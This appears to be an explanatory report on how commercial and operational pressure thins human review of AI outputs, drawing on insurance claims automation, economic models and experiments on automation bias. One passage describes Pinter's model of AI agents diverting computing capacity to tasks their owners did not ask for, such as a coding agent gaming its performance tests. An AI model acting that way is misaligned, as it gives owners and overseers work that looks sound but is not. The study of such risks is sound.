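# Commercial and operational pressure on AI oversight, and who should be responsible for it

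## What overseeing an AI system involves and who can answer for it

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means people monitoring an AI system or its outputs, with the power to correct, override or stop it. Organisations that use AI to settle insurance claims, read medical scans or screen job applicants commonly present oversight as a safeguard, and some laws require it. The reasoning is that AI systems make mistakes, some of which harm people, and a person who knows the work can catch them in time. Whether that person does catch them depends a good deal on working conditions. Pressure on companies to release products before their rivals, or on offices to clear backlogs, may make the checks quicker and less thorough, and people disagree about who should be responsible if that happens.

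The developer is the organisation that builds an AI system, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it in its own work. The reviewer is the person assigned to check the system's outputs or actions. These roles can overlap. For example, a company may deploy a system it developed. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a radiologist who uses a diagnostic tool, overrides its wrong readings and reports the pattern of errors to others.

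### One claim, from model to payment

In July 2025 the insurer Allianz launched Project Nemo in Australia to handle claims for food that spoils in storm-related power cuts. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* explains the system through an imagined customer in Adelaide named Laura. She loses 250 Australian dollars' worth of food in a 20-hour power cut and files a claim online.

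Seven AI agents then take over, each a program that does one part of the job. A planner starts the workflow, and a cyber agent handles data security. One agent checks that Laura's policy covers spoiled food, another looks for a weather event that matches her claim, a third looks for signs of fraud, and a fourth works out the payment. An audit agent summarizes what the others decided for a claims handler, who makes the payment decision. The process takes less than five minutes from filing to the final human review.

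So the human handler comes in at the end and works from a summary. If the weather agent has matched Laura's claim to a storm in the wrong district, the summary may still read well, and the handler will notice the mistake only by opening the weather record or by knowing something about that week's storms.

Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* describes other places where a person can step in. Experienced handlers take over potential rejections, staff are trained to challenge the AI's recommendations, and managers have dashboards that compare its outputs with actual claim outcomes. In the company's German pet insurance, the system sends a claim to a human expert when it is uncertain. In 2025, it processed 49.7% of German pet insurance claims fully automatically.

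Allianz describes its AI in general as having a human in the loop, and evidently uses the phrase for both its food claims, where a person decides every payment, and its pet claims, where about half go through with no individual decision by a person. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications built on language models, distinguishes human-in-the-loop review, where a reviewer checks each output before it takes effect, from human-on-the-loop monitoring, where a supervisor watches the system's aggregate behaviour. Someone watching the dashboard might notice that the system underpays one type of claim, but probably not that it underpaid Laura. Gaube and colleagues also describe a compliance layer, where, for instance, a hospital's compliance officer acts on patients' reports by ordering that a model be retrained.

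When people review only some of an AI system's outputs, oversight depends as much on how those outputs are selected as on the reviewers. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), an exploratory study of AI assurance in public services, makes this point, though it did not test how well reviewers performed. If a system refers only low-confidence cases for review, even an expert reviewer will not see the mistakes it makes with high confidence.

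### What a reviewer needs

Oversight is meaningful when the reviewer has the time, information, skill, authority and protection needed to disagree with the system. Regulators use similar tests. For example, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), asks whether a person can exercise real influence over a decision before it takes effect, with the authority, discretion and competence to change it.

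*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) draws on Sterz and colleagues, who hold that an overseer is effective only with the means to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, command of their own faculties (which a fatigued reviewer lacks) and the motivation to do the job properly. These conditions describe the person, but reviewers also need time and protection, which their employer has to supply because they can hardly do so themselves.

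Faas and colleagues ran workshops that illustrate how time can limit oversight. They gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of student tests, with two exercises of 41 answers each, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every test one by one, and found this ineffective and frustrating.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends a maximum workload for each shift and no other duties during oversight work. It suggests occasionally testing reviewers' skill by having them decide without the system's help. It also asks for a formal power to halt the whole system without risk of reprisal, and for reviews after a failure that look for root causes instead of a scapegoat.

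Formal authority to override an automated system is easy to grant, but the people overseeing it may lack the conditions they need to use that authority. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support they got. Client advisers had the power to override the category. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) reports that they were hindered by heavy workloads, too little training, no clear guidance on when to override, and in some places local managers who discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. *LAAF* lists an institution's willingness to accept the consequences of an override among the things an oversight mechanism cannot guarantee.

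### How checking becomes nominal

Oversight is lax when it exists on paper but is too thin, too late or too deferential to catch the errors it is meant to catch. One psychological cause of this deference is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output despite evidence that it is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on advanced AI, describes two ways this happens: people overlook the signs of an error, or they assume the system's judgement is better than their own. How strong the effect is depends on the task, the interface and how accountable the person is. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems (called "providers" in EU law) to supply them in a form that helps reviewers stay aware of this tendency.

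Thinness is mostly arithmetic. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes it as

V × L ≤ C

where V is the number of outputs that need review in a given period, L is the reviewer time that each one needs at the proper depth, and C is the reviewer time available. If the left side exceeds the right, some outputs get no review or each gets less than it needs. Naito has in mind fields such as patent examination, where anyone may submit, and calls the rule an uncalibrated hypothesis. But the bare arithmetic holds for a claims office too.

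In an invented example, ten claims handlers each have six hours a day for reviewing, or 3,600 minutes in total. A proper review takes six minutes, so they can review 600 claims a day. After a storm, 2,400 claims arrive in a day, which leaves a minute and a half for each. The AI gets 5% of claims wrong, and the handlers catch 80% of the errors when they have six minutes but only 40% when they rush.

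| | Ordinary day | After the storm |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 600 | 2,400 |
| Minutes per claim | 6 | 1.5 |
| AI errors | 30 | 120 |
| Errors caught | 24 | 48 |
| Errors missed | 6 | 72 |

Volume has risen fourfold and missed errors twelvefold. The doubling of errors caught is perhaps more worrying because, as Naito points out, an institution responds to the errors it sees, which are the ones its reviewers detect. A manager who counted corrections would conclude that the handlers were doing more good than ever.

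*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for when AI agents work faster than people can review them. Repeated requests for approval wear reviewers down until they approve by reflex, and this can go on for a long time before a failure reveals it.

It is hard to tell from outside whether a reviewer is exercising independent judgement. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for cases where a reviewer is formally present but has no practical capacity for such judgement. The paper also warns that if a reviewer approves nearly everything unchanged, the approval rate alone cannot show whether the model is very good or the review is ceremonial. It would help to plant known errors among the cases and count how many the reviewers find, as the paper proposes.

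### Two kinds of pressure

Commercial pressure comes from competitors, customers, investors or cost targets, and pushes an organisation to release or adopt AI sooner or more cheaply. Operational pressure comes from deadlines, quotas, staffing, or the volume or pace of the work.

Allianz's Project Nemo faces both operational and commercial pressure. The operational pressure comes from the surge in claims after a storm, which happens regardless of what Allianz's competitors do. The company also advertises that the project went live in under 100 days and cut processing and settlement time by 80%, the sort of results that customers and investors reward. Neither the surges nor the advertised results show that anyone at Allianz checks claims badly. Speed may even help if, as the company says, the agents do the routine work and leave handlers more time for hard cases.

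An organisation can face severe operational pressure even without competitors. Robodebt, an Australian government scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019, matched tax data against what welfare recipients had reported and issued debt notices where the two differed. The government had no rival in providing welfare, but according to the EDPS, performance targets favoured the number of notices over their accuracy, and many staff processed notices without proper review.

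Developers are probably more familiar with commercial pressure than with operational pressure. Bengio and colleagues note that a company that delays a model for further testing risks losing market share to a less cautious competitor, while many of the harms from AI fall on third parties. The two pressures also increase each other. For example, if an insurer cuts its claims team to save money, the remaining handlers will be under more operational pressure when the next storm brings a rise in claims.

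### What the evidence has to show

To say that pressure weakens oversight and that people suffer for it is to make four claims in a row. For the claims office they would run like this:

1. Pressure changes staffing, targets or release dates. The insurer raises the number of claims that each handler must close in a day.
2. Those changes alter how people check. The handler stops opening the weather record and reads only the summary.
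3. Weaker checking lets errors through. The handler refuses a valid claim because the summary wrongly reports no storm.
4. The errors cause harm. Laura goes without money that Allianz owes her.

The argument depends on all four, and any of them can fail. An insurer might cut its claims staff because the tool has improved, and a handler who reads only summaries misses nothing as long as the summaries are right. Some errors that get through are too small to do much harm.

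Most evidence bears on only one or two of these links. Naito cites research on patent examiners whose promotions reduced the hours they had for each application. After promotion, they searched less and granted more patents, which were less often valid. This is good evidence that less time weakens checking and that weaker checking lets errors through. We learn little from it about why a patent office sets the hours it does or how much harm an invalid patent causes.

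Other kinds of evidence also have gaps. In an experiment, researchers usually impose the deadline, so the result cannot show whether real firms would do the same. Company records may show how quickly staff approve AI outputs but not which approvals were mistaken. An official investigation can trace a single disaster from the budget decision to the victim, but because it starts from a known failure, it is a poor guide to how often such failures occur. Research on how people oversee AI in real workplaces is only beginning. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of programmers who supervise software agents, describes most existing work as either controlled studies of mostly artificial tasks or conceptual argument.

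### Two senses of responsibility

Maria Janssen, Chief Transformation Officer at Allianz Services, says of Project Nemo that "the ultimate responsibility always rests with a claims professional." This could mean that a claims professional is responsible for oversight, with the job of checking and deciding. It could also mean that a claims professional is responsible after a failure, and takes the blame or even pays when the decision is wrong.

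The financial loss from a wrong decision and the blame for it may fall on different parties. If a handler approves a payment that Allianz does not owe, Allianz loses the money. If the handler refuses a valid claim, Laura, the claimant, loses the money unless she successfully contests the decision. The handler loses no money in either case but may well be blamed. Naito cites Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is held responsible for a system without having meaningful control over it.

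The more parties are involved, the harder it is to tell who is responsible. Bengio and colleagues observe that responsibility for AI harms is spread over model developers, application builders, deployers and users, and that a harm is often difficult to trace to a particular design choice. The same problem can arise within a single office. When Gaube and colleagues tried out their framework on a hiring system with two designated overseers, they found a risk that responsibility would diffuse between the two.

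Some would place responsibility for oversight on the individual firm, which chooses the system, decides how many people will check it and keeps the savings. Others would hold those who shape the operating context responsible for making careful checking possible. This context is the staffing, deadlines, customers, investors, insurers and professional norms that a firm or reviewer works under. Still others would place responsibility on the regulator, which could set minimum standards and inspect firms for compliance, so that careful firms do not lose business to competitors that check less carefully.

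## Economic and organisational models of weak checking

A firm that uses AI pays for its own reviewers, while other people often bear the harm from errors those reviewers miss. Even careful, well-informed managers may therefore check less than would be best for everyone. The size of the shortfall depends on the firm's liability share, the fraction of the harm from its AI errors that the firm ends up paying for.

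### What a missed error costs the firm

Suppose a firm's AI makes 1,000 decisions a day, 20 of them wrong, and each error that gets through costs someone outside the firm €1,000. Reviewers cost €1 a minute. They catch 20% of the errors if they spend one minute on each decision, and 80% if they spend six.

| | No review | One-minute skim | Six-minute review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of review | €0 | €1,000 | €6,000 |
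| Errors missed | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| Harm to outsiders | €20,000 | €16,000 | €4,000 |
| Total cost to society | €20,000 | €17,000 | €10,000 |

Careful review is clearly best for society. But the firm pays for all of the review and only part of the harm, so it compares different totals. If λ is its liability share, its daily cost in euros is

- 20,000λ with no review,
- 1,000 + 16,000λ with a skim,
- 6,000 + 4,000λ with careful review.

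Skimming becomes cheaper for the firm than no review when λ, the share of the harm it pays for, exceeds 0.25, because the skim costs €1,000 and prevents €4,000 of harm. Careful review becomes cheaper than skimming when λ exceeds about 0.42, because the extra five minutes cost €5,000 and prevent another €12,000 of harm. So a firm that pays for 10% of the harm skips review, one that pays for 30% skims, and one that pays for 50% reviews carefully.

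The firm that skims is perhaps the most troubling of these, because it can truthfully say that a person looks at every decision even though 16 of the 20 errors get through.

Commercial pressure makes review more expensive. If customers are waiting, or a rival will answer them first, each minute of review might cost the firm another €0.50 in delay. The thresholds for skimming and careful review then rise to 0.375 and 0.625, so a firm that pays for half the harm switches from careful review to skimming. Careful review would still be best for society, costing €13,000 a day against €17,500 for skimming, even if the whole cost of delay is a loss to society rather than business that moves to a competitor.

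A liability share can be well below one for ordinary reasons. The victim may never learn of the error, or may not think €1,000 is worth a lawsuit. A firm may also be unable to pay for a very large harm, which is one of the reasons the legal economist Steven Shavell gave for not relying on liability alone.

Less checking is sometimes the right choice, however. If the AI improved to six mistakes a day, a skim would cost society €5,800 and careful review €7,200. With 20 mistakes a day, a skim is also better for society if reviewers cost more than €2.40 a minute. So a fall in review time is weak evidence of lax oversight unless we also know how often the AI is wrong and how much its errors cost.

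### Cheap automation and scarce reviewers

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, extend this sort of reasoning to a whole economy in which AI agents do much of the work. They compare the cost of automating a task, which falls as computing power and knowledge accumulate, with the cost of having a person verify the result. For a given task they write the cost of verification as

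c = w × t / S

where w is the reviewer's wage, t is how long it takes to find out whether the work was right, and S is the reviewer's stock of experience. Cheaper computing doesn't directly lower any of these.

They argue that a firm can automate a task safely only if automation costs less than a human's wage and verification costs less than the firm is willing to spend on it. They call the set of tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify the "Runaway Risk Zone". An insurance claim for spoiled food probably falls outside the zone, since a claims handler can check it against a weather record in minutes. Corporate strategy advice may fall inside it, because it takes years to find out whether the advice was good.

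Their over-deployment result concerns a firm that decides how many agents to use and how much to spend on verification. For a given amount of AI work L, the firm chooses the verification budget B that minimises

C(B) + ℓ(1 − τ)(1 − s(B))L

C(B) is the cost of verification, and s(B) is the share of the AI's work that the firm can verify with budget B. τ measures how well the AI's behaviour matches what people intended. ℓ is the price the firm pays for work that is both unverified and misaligned, and it plays the same role as the liability share in the worked example.

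The firm's best budget rises with ℓ and L, and falls as τ improves. More deployment therefore gives a firm more reason to verify, if failures cost it something. As ℓ approaches zero, the budget falls to the feasible minimum, and firms deploy agents they can't check, keep the savings and leave the risk to others. Catalini and colleagues expect expert reviewers to end up in fields such as healthcare, finance and defence, where failures are expensive for the firm.

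Catalini and colleagues also treat verification as a public good, because a firm that checks its AI carefully produces tools, precedents and safety knowledge that other firms can use. In the worked example, a liability share just above 0.42 was enough for the best outcome, but only because the firm had just three levels of review to choose from. In Catalini and colleagues' model, effort varies continuously, so any share below one leaves some shortfall in checking.

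A shortage of reviewers makes this worse. If demand doubled their price to €2 a minute in the worked example, the thresholds would also double, to 0.5 and about 0.83. Catalini and colleagues argue that AI may also reduce the future supply of reviewers, because it takes over the routine work that junior staff used to learn from. They warn that if a firm responds to the shortage by using AI to check AI, the two systems may miss the same errors, in which case the firm gains confidence without catching many more of them.

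Catalini and colleagues present the over-deployment argument as a sketch and leave the full formal treatment for a later version. The argument also depends on verification staying expensive while automation gets cheap, which will be true of only some work. They themselves point out that people can check a mathematical proof without knowing how the AI found it.

### Paying for what managers can count

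The discussion so far has assumed that reviewers do whatever the firm decides. In practice the firm has to get them to do it, and it can measure how many cases they close much more easily than how carefully they read each one.

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies an employer who can measure only some parts of a worker's job. The worker earns a fixed sum plus a bonus that depends on measured output. Because the worker's attention is limited, rewarding one part of the job draws attention away from the rest. In the paper's main example, teachers whose pay depends on test scores may drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

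A person reviewing AI output for six hours a day could do 60 careful reviews or 360 skims. With a bonus of €0.50 per case, the careful reviews would earn €30 and the skims €180. The careful reviewer would earn €150 less a day and look much less productive in the firm's records.

Holmstrom and Milgrom model this kind of job with a building contractor who divides time between something measurable, such as finishing on schedule, and something unmeasurable, such as attention to detail. They assume that the job is worthless to the homeowner if the contractor spends no time on the unmeasurable part. They prove that the best contract then pays no bonus, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk. Any bonus for punctuality would lead the contractor to focus only on punctuality. With a fixed fee, the contractor is willing to do a normal amount of work and to divide it as the homeowner asks.

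Holmstrom and Milgrom developed their model partly to explain why employers use bonuses so little. Their answer is that sensible employers see that targets can ruin careful work, and so pay a fixed wage. The model therefore does not predict that any target a firm sets will ruin careful work. A firm that sets its reviewers a quota, or orders staff to double their output with AI as one software company did, may measure quality well enough for the target to be safe, as factories that pay by the piece often do. It may not care much about errors, perhaps because few of them cost it money. Or its managers may have made a mistake, although the model assumes they don't.

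Under this model, a firm could improve checking by making care measurable, for instance by planting known errors as Kasneci and Kasneci propose. It could also separate the jobs. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should give easily measured tasks to one worker and hard-to-measure tasks to another, and give the first worker stronger incentives. This fits the European Data Protection Supervisor's advice that people should have no other duties while they oversee a system.

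### A race with one winner

Developers face a different kind of pressure when being first is worth far more than being second. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of precaution between 0 (none) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its precaution, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to the team's level of precaution, and otherwise causes a disaster.

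A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e is the enmity between teams. Enmity ranges from 0, where teams don't care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster. Each team chooses the precaution that is best for it, given what the others choose.

One might expect teams to behave more safely if they knew where they stood. In this model they are always safest when they know nobody's capability, including their own. The formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

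| What each team knows | e = 1, μ = 2 | e = 0.5, μ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 78% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

When μ is 2, the range of capability is twice the most a team can gain by dropping all precautions, so skipping precautions helps less. When μ is 0.5, skipping precautions matters more than capability, and the risks are high whatever the teams know.

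The reason lies in close races. A team that knows nothing must weigh a slightly higher average chance of winning against a greater risk of disaster in races it would have won anyway. A leader that can see a rival just behind has to cut precautions until the rival no longer gains by undercutting it. The leader's level of precaution then equals the gap in capability divided by e (or complete safety, if the gap is large enough). But when enmity and μ are both low, full information is safer than each team knowing only its own capability (right-hand column).

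Adding teams usually makes a disaster more likely, though Armstrong and colleagues find an exception when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. A team that causes a disaster suffers from it too, but teams still cut precautions because they would also lose if a rival succeeded.

Later models complicate the advice about information. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance under a shared risk of disaster, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace. This result probably differs from that of *Racing to the Precipice* because the teams in that model choose only once, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms observe each other's progress and respond, so one can hold back for as long as it sees the other doing so. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*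 (2026) adds a delay before rivals can observe a firm's internal capabilities, which is closer to the situation of AI companies that keep their strongest models private.

There is also a little experimental evidence on racing. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had people play a two-player race in which unsafe moves brought a larger immediate reward and faster progress, but raised the risk of a setback for a player who won or tied. Falling behind made players more likely to choose unsafe moves. This roughly matches the race model, where weak teams are the ones that take risks if teams know only their own capability.

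All this applies more to the release of a powerful new model than to an insurer's claims office. An insurer that settles claims more slowly than its rival for a month will probably keep most of its customers.

### Drift without a decision

In each of these models, somebody chooses the level of checking, or at least the targets that determine it. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes how checking can weaken when nobody makes such a choice. Rasmussen, who worked on industrial risk, pictures work as movement within a space with three boundaries. The firm goes bankrupt beyond the first, the workload becomes unacceptable beyond the second, and the work is no longer safe beyond the third.

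Managers look for savings to avoid bankruptcy, and workers look for easier ways to do the job to avoid overload. People also vary how they work from day to day, so they keep discovering small shortcuts. Seeking savings and seeking easier methods both tend to move the work towards the limit of safe operation, and people may not know exactly where that limit is until they have crossed it.

The AI in the worked example is right in 98% of cases, so a reviewer who accepts its answer without opening the record will nearly always be right too. The reviewer would therefore get very little warning that skipping the check is risky. After a few weeks, the office may routinely review claims this way.

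Extra layers of checking can hide the drift. Rasmussen argues that when a system has several defences, the failure of one has no immediate visible effect, so defences tend to decay under pressure to save money. Suppose the firm has two independent checks that each catch 80% of errors. Of the 20 errors a day, fewer than one gets through on average. If one check decays until it catches only 20%, about three get through, which a manager could easily put down to a bad week. If the other check decays to the same level, about 13 get through.

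Rasmussen's main illustration is the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987. The causes included overloaded trucks, too many passengers, equipment that added weight, pressure on the timetable and a change in docking procedure. People in different departments were trying to keep costs down, and in their daily work they couldn't see how their decisions combined. Rasmussen thinks that in such cases, if people had prevented the mistake that set off the accident, another mistake would very likely have set it off later.

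Some familiar remedies therefore look weak. Rasmussen expects people to adapt to a larger safety margin and use it up, and safety campaigns to work only while they continue. He thinks the most promising approach is to show people where the boundary is and let them practise near it. For AI review, that might mean telling reviewers each week how many planted errors they missed.

Rasmussen draws on reports about the disasters at Bhopal, Flixborough, Chernobyl and Zeebrugge. Such reports wouldn't cover an organisation that drifted for a while and then noticed. So although the tendency the model describes seems quite plausible, the model doesn't show how fast organisations drift or how many correct themselves.

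### How prices and customers can push the other way

Some economic models are more favourable to markets. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Pinter (2026) considers AI agents that divert part of a firm's computing capacity to a task the owner didn't ask for. For example, a coding agent might work on passing its performance tests instead of producing software the firm can use. The agent's objective combines the firm's expected profit with a score from the unauthorised task, and the owner can't directly control how the agent divides the capacity.

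Falling wages limit how much capacity AI agents divert from useful work. When agents across the economy divert capacity, human engineers have less useful AI work to combine with their own, so firms want fewer engineers and wages fall. Lower wages make each additional unit of useful AI work more profitable. Because the agents' objectives include profit, they divert less than they would have at the old wage.

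The restraint has limits. Pinter assumes that total diversion raises the probability of a common loss, which destroys part of the output of the whole economy. Such a loss would reduce profits but not the agents' scores, so a higher chance of it makes useful work less rewarding relative to diversion. The economy may then settle at either a low or a high level of diversion.

Pinter next lets owners pay for verification, such as hidden tests that make it harder for an agent to earn credit for bad code. Owners may buy too much or too little of it. Each owner decides how much to verify based on the current wage, but when all of them verify more, useful production expands and wages rise, so each gains less than expected. Without common risk, a small coordinated cut in verification would therefore improve welfare. With common risk, verification also protects everyone else, so the same cut could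 raise or lower welfare.

In Pinter's model, welfare rises if firms together shift a little spending from AI capacity to verification. Useful output stays about the same, the AI agents divert less, and a common loss becomes less likely. A single firm has too little reason to make this shift alone, because it treats the common risk as something it can't affect.

To get a sense of scale, Pinter asked four language models for plausible values. Their central answers imply that agents divert between 1% and 7% of capacity and that the yearly chance of a common loss is between 0.1% and 1.3%. These are guesses about 10,000 imaginary software firms, so they are very weak evidence about real ones.

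The risk of losing customers may also lead a firm to review carefully. In the worked example, a firm with a liability share of 0.1 pays €100 for each missed error and so skips review. If the victim is a customer who would leave, and the firm would lose €400 in future profit, each missed error costs it €500 and careful review becomes the cheapest option. But if only one victim in four realises what happened, the expected loss of future profit falls to €100, each missed error costs the firm €200 on average, and it skips review again.

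*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) finds that competition can strengthen this effect. In its model, one developer supplies a language model to several competing deployers, who bear the reputational losses and penalties from accidents. Tsoy gives the example of travel agencies whose chatbot might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from its rivals, so competing deployers generally invest more in safety than would maximise their joint profits.

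Tsoy finds that a developer may invest too little in safety because it doesn't receive the full benefit of making its model safer. Tsoy also finds that a legal minimum raises this investment, though a strict one reduces profits and might slow adoption or drive the developer out of the market.

Competing deployers may still invest too little. They invest more than would maximise the industry's profit, but that benchmark leaves out any harm that costs the industry nothing. Tsoy also sets aside catastrophic risks and studies smaller errors that more training data can reduce.

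Reputation also depends on people being able to see how good the checking is and go elsewhere. A job applicant wrongly rejected by a screening tool is not a customer and may never find out why. Catalini and colleagues fear a similar problem for business customers of AI services. If these customers can't tell carefully verified work from unverified work, they will buy the cheaper unverified work, and careful firms will lose business.

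### Which assumptions matter most

Pinter disagrees with Catalini and colleagues less than it seems, because they consider losses to different parties. When Pinter leaves out common risk, a misbehaving agent mainly hurts the firm that owns it, which loses useful output and so has a strong reason to fix the problem. Catalini and colleagues are concerned with losses that fall on other people. A coding agent that cheats on its employer's tests fits Pinter's model quite well, while an insurance tool that refuses valid claims better fits the model from Catalini and colleagues. The same firm could easily use both tools and check the coding agent much more carefully.

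What each party can observe also matters a great deal. Errors harm a firm's reputation only if customers notice them, and a bonus is safe only if managers can observe how carefully people work. Information about each other may be dangerous for rival developers if they make one irreversible choice, but useful if they can keep adjusting to each other.

Suppose a firm's review times have fallen by half. The models suggest at least four possible explanations: the firm pays for too little of the harm it causes, a quota rewards speed, the office's standards have gradually slipped, or the AI has improved. Observing how the firm responds to changes would help to distinguish them. If low liability is the cause, review times should rise when the firm has to pay for more of the harm. If the quota is the cause, dropping it should help without any change in the law. If standards have slipped, managers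 will probably be surprised by the results of a test with planted errors.

None of the models can show how common these problems are, what share of liability a real firm bears, or what proportion of errors a review catches. The rest of the worked example depends on those catch rates. If six minutes of review caught only 30% of errors instead of 80%, careful review would cost society €20,000 a day, the same as no review, and the firm that skims would be doing the right thing.

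## Experiments on time pressure, incentives and reliance on AI

Experimenters can measure how many errors a hurried reviewer catches, which economists have to assume in their models. They usually give people advice from an AI that is sometimes wrong, vary the time limit or the reward, and count the mistakes. Because the experimenters set the pressure themselves, it isn't tied to other differences between workplaces, such as busy offices also buying better software.

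### Pathologists against a countdown

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested 28 people who work in pathology, most with more than 15 years' experience. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images of stained tissue. Doctors need this estimate because a genetic test can wrongly come back negative if the sample contains too little tumour.

Each expert first judged 20 images alone. Two weeks later, they judged the same images with an AI's estimate on the screen. In both rounds, half of the images had a ten-second countdown. The AI was a functioning cell detector. Its estimates were very accurate on about half of the images and far off on many of the others.

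| Average error, in percentage points | No countdown | Ten seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| With AI | 11.7 | 12.2 |

On average, experts who had the AI and a ten-second countdown were closer to the truth than experts who worked alone without a countdown. The improvement from AI was statistically significant. The harm from the countdown was barely significant when the experts worked alone and not significant when they had the AI.

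Rosbach and colleagues measured reliance by how far an expert moved towards the AI. If I is the expert's first estimate, A the AI's estimate and F the expert's final one, the score is

|F − I| / (|F − A| + |F − I|)

A score of 0 means the expert ignored the AI's estimate, and 1 means they adopted it. An expert who moved from 20% to 30% after seeing an AI estimate of 40% would score 10 / (10 + 10) = 0.5. The average score rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

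This increase made some sense, because the experts' own estimates were worse when they hurried. They could also tell good advice from bad to some extent. The AI's weight in the final answer was about 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than the expert's first estimate, and about 0.30 when it was further away. But 0.30 is still a lot of weight to give advice that makes the answer worse.

To measure automation bias, the researchers used a cut-off of 25% tumour cells, the minimum for one kind of DNA sequencing. They counted the cases where an expert was on the right side of the cut-off when working alone but on the wrong side when given a wrong AI estimate. This happened in 38 of the 560 judgements made with AI, or about 7%. In another 29 cases, the expert moved from the wrong side to the right one, in agreement with the AI. The AI reduced the average error, but experts who switched sides to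 agree with it were wrong slightly more often than right.

Automation bias occurred in 19 cases with the countdown and 19 without it, so the countdown did not make the bias more common. The average error in these cases was larger with the countdown, at 27.8 points against 19.4, and Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made the bias more severe. The evidence for this is weak, while the evidence for the rise in reliance is stronger. Errors varied widely within both sets of 19 cases, and the researchers did not test whether the difference in average error was significant.

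The experiment also had no group that judged the images twice without AI. Pathologists often disagree about tumour percentages, so some of the 38 experts' reversals might have happened anyway.

### Why pressure does not always raise reliance

*Offloading Score* (2026) introduces a score for how much of a task people hand over to AI. The paper describes the evidence that time pressure increases reliance on external tools as "robust". In its experiment, programmers had either one hour or four to build a web application with any AI tools they liked, with 20 people in each group. The experiment was meant to validate the score, which was supposed to be higher for the people with one hour. Because the experiment assumed the effect of time pressure, it can't be much of an independent test of that effect.

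Rosbach and colleagues call the earlier findings mixed. They cite *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids* (Rieger and Manzey, 2020) as one example of lower reliance under time pressure, though its main results concern accuracy. The study gave people either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect X-rays of luggage. When automated advice appeared before people inspected the bag, time pressure made them less accurate whether they had the advice or not. When the advice came after their own inspection, time pressure reduced accuracy only for people who worked without it.

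The order may matter for an insurer too, because a claims handler who starts with the AI's summary is in the same position as the screeners who saw the advice first. Asking handlers to form their own view before reading the summary might protect them somewhat, but it would take up some of the time the summary is meant to save.

In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (2021), Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey looked more closely at how people search. Their 45 novice participants uncovered each X-ray bit by bit with a mouse and had either five or ten seconds to decide whether the bag contained a gun or knife. For half of the bags, they had advice from an aid that was right 85% of the time. Accuracy fell from 90.4% with ten seconds to 83.7% with five, mainly because people missed more weapons. Some of the misses may have been timeouts, because failing to answer counted as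 deciding that the bag was safe.

The people with five seconds showed no sign of relying more on the aid. They had little reason to, since participants were right 88.3% of the time without it and 86.3% with it. But when a bag contained no weapon, both time pressure and the aid led people to uncover less of the image before deciding. In *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, Rieger and Manzey likewise found that people doing a simulated medical task searched less when they were hurried and when they had an aid.

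Rieger and colleagues point out that the earlier studies in which time pressure increased dependence used much tighter time limits, and that their own aid was only moderately reliable and the task fairly easy. People probably rely on a tool when they have almost no time and the tool is better than they are at the task. If it is no better, hurrying can still make their checks less thorough without making them trust it more. A manager who monitored only how often reviewers agreed with the AI would not notice that their checks had become less thorough.

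### How often wrong advice gets through

The 7% from the pathology experiment is a share of all the judgements made with AI, including those where the AI was right, so it can be low even when reviewers accept most of the AI's errors. If an AI is wrong in one case in ten, the rate can't exceed 10%, even if reviewers accept every error. The same caution applies to the range of 6% to 11% that Rosbach and colleagues quote from a review of other medical studies.

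Rates look very different when researchers count only the cases with wrong advice. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives these results for the share of mammograms that radiologists rated correctly:

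| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

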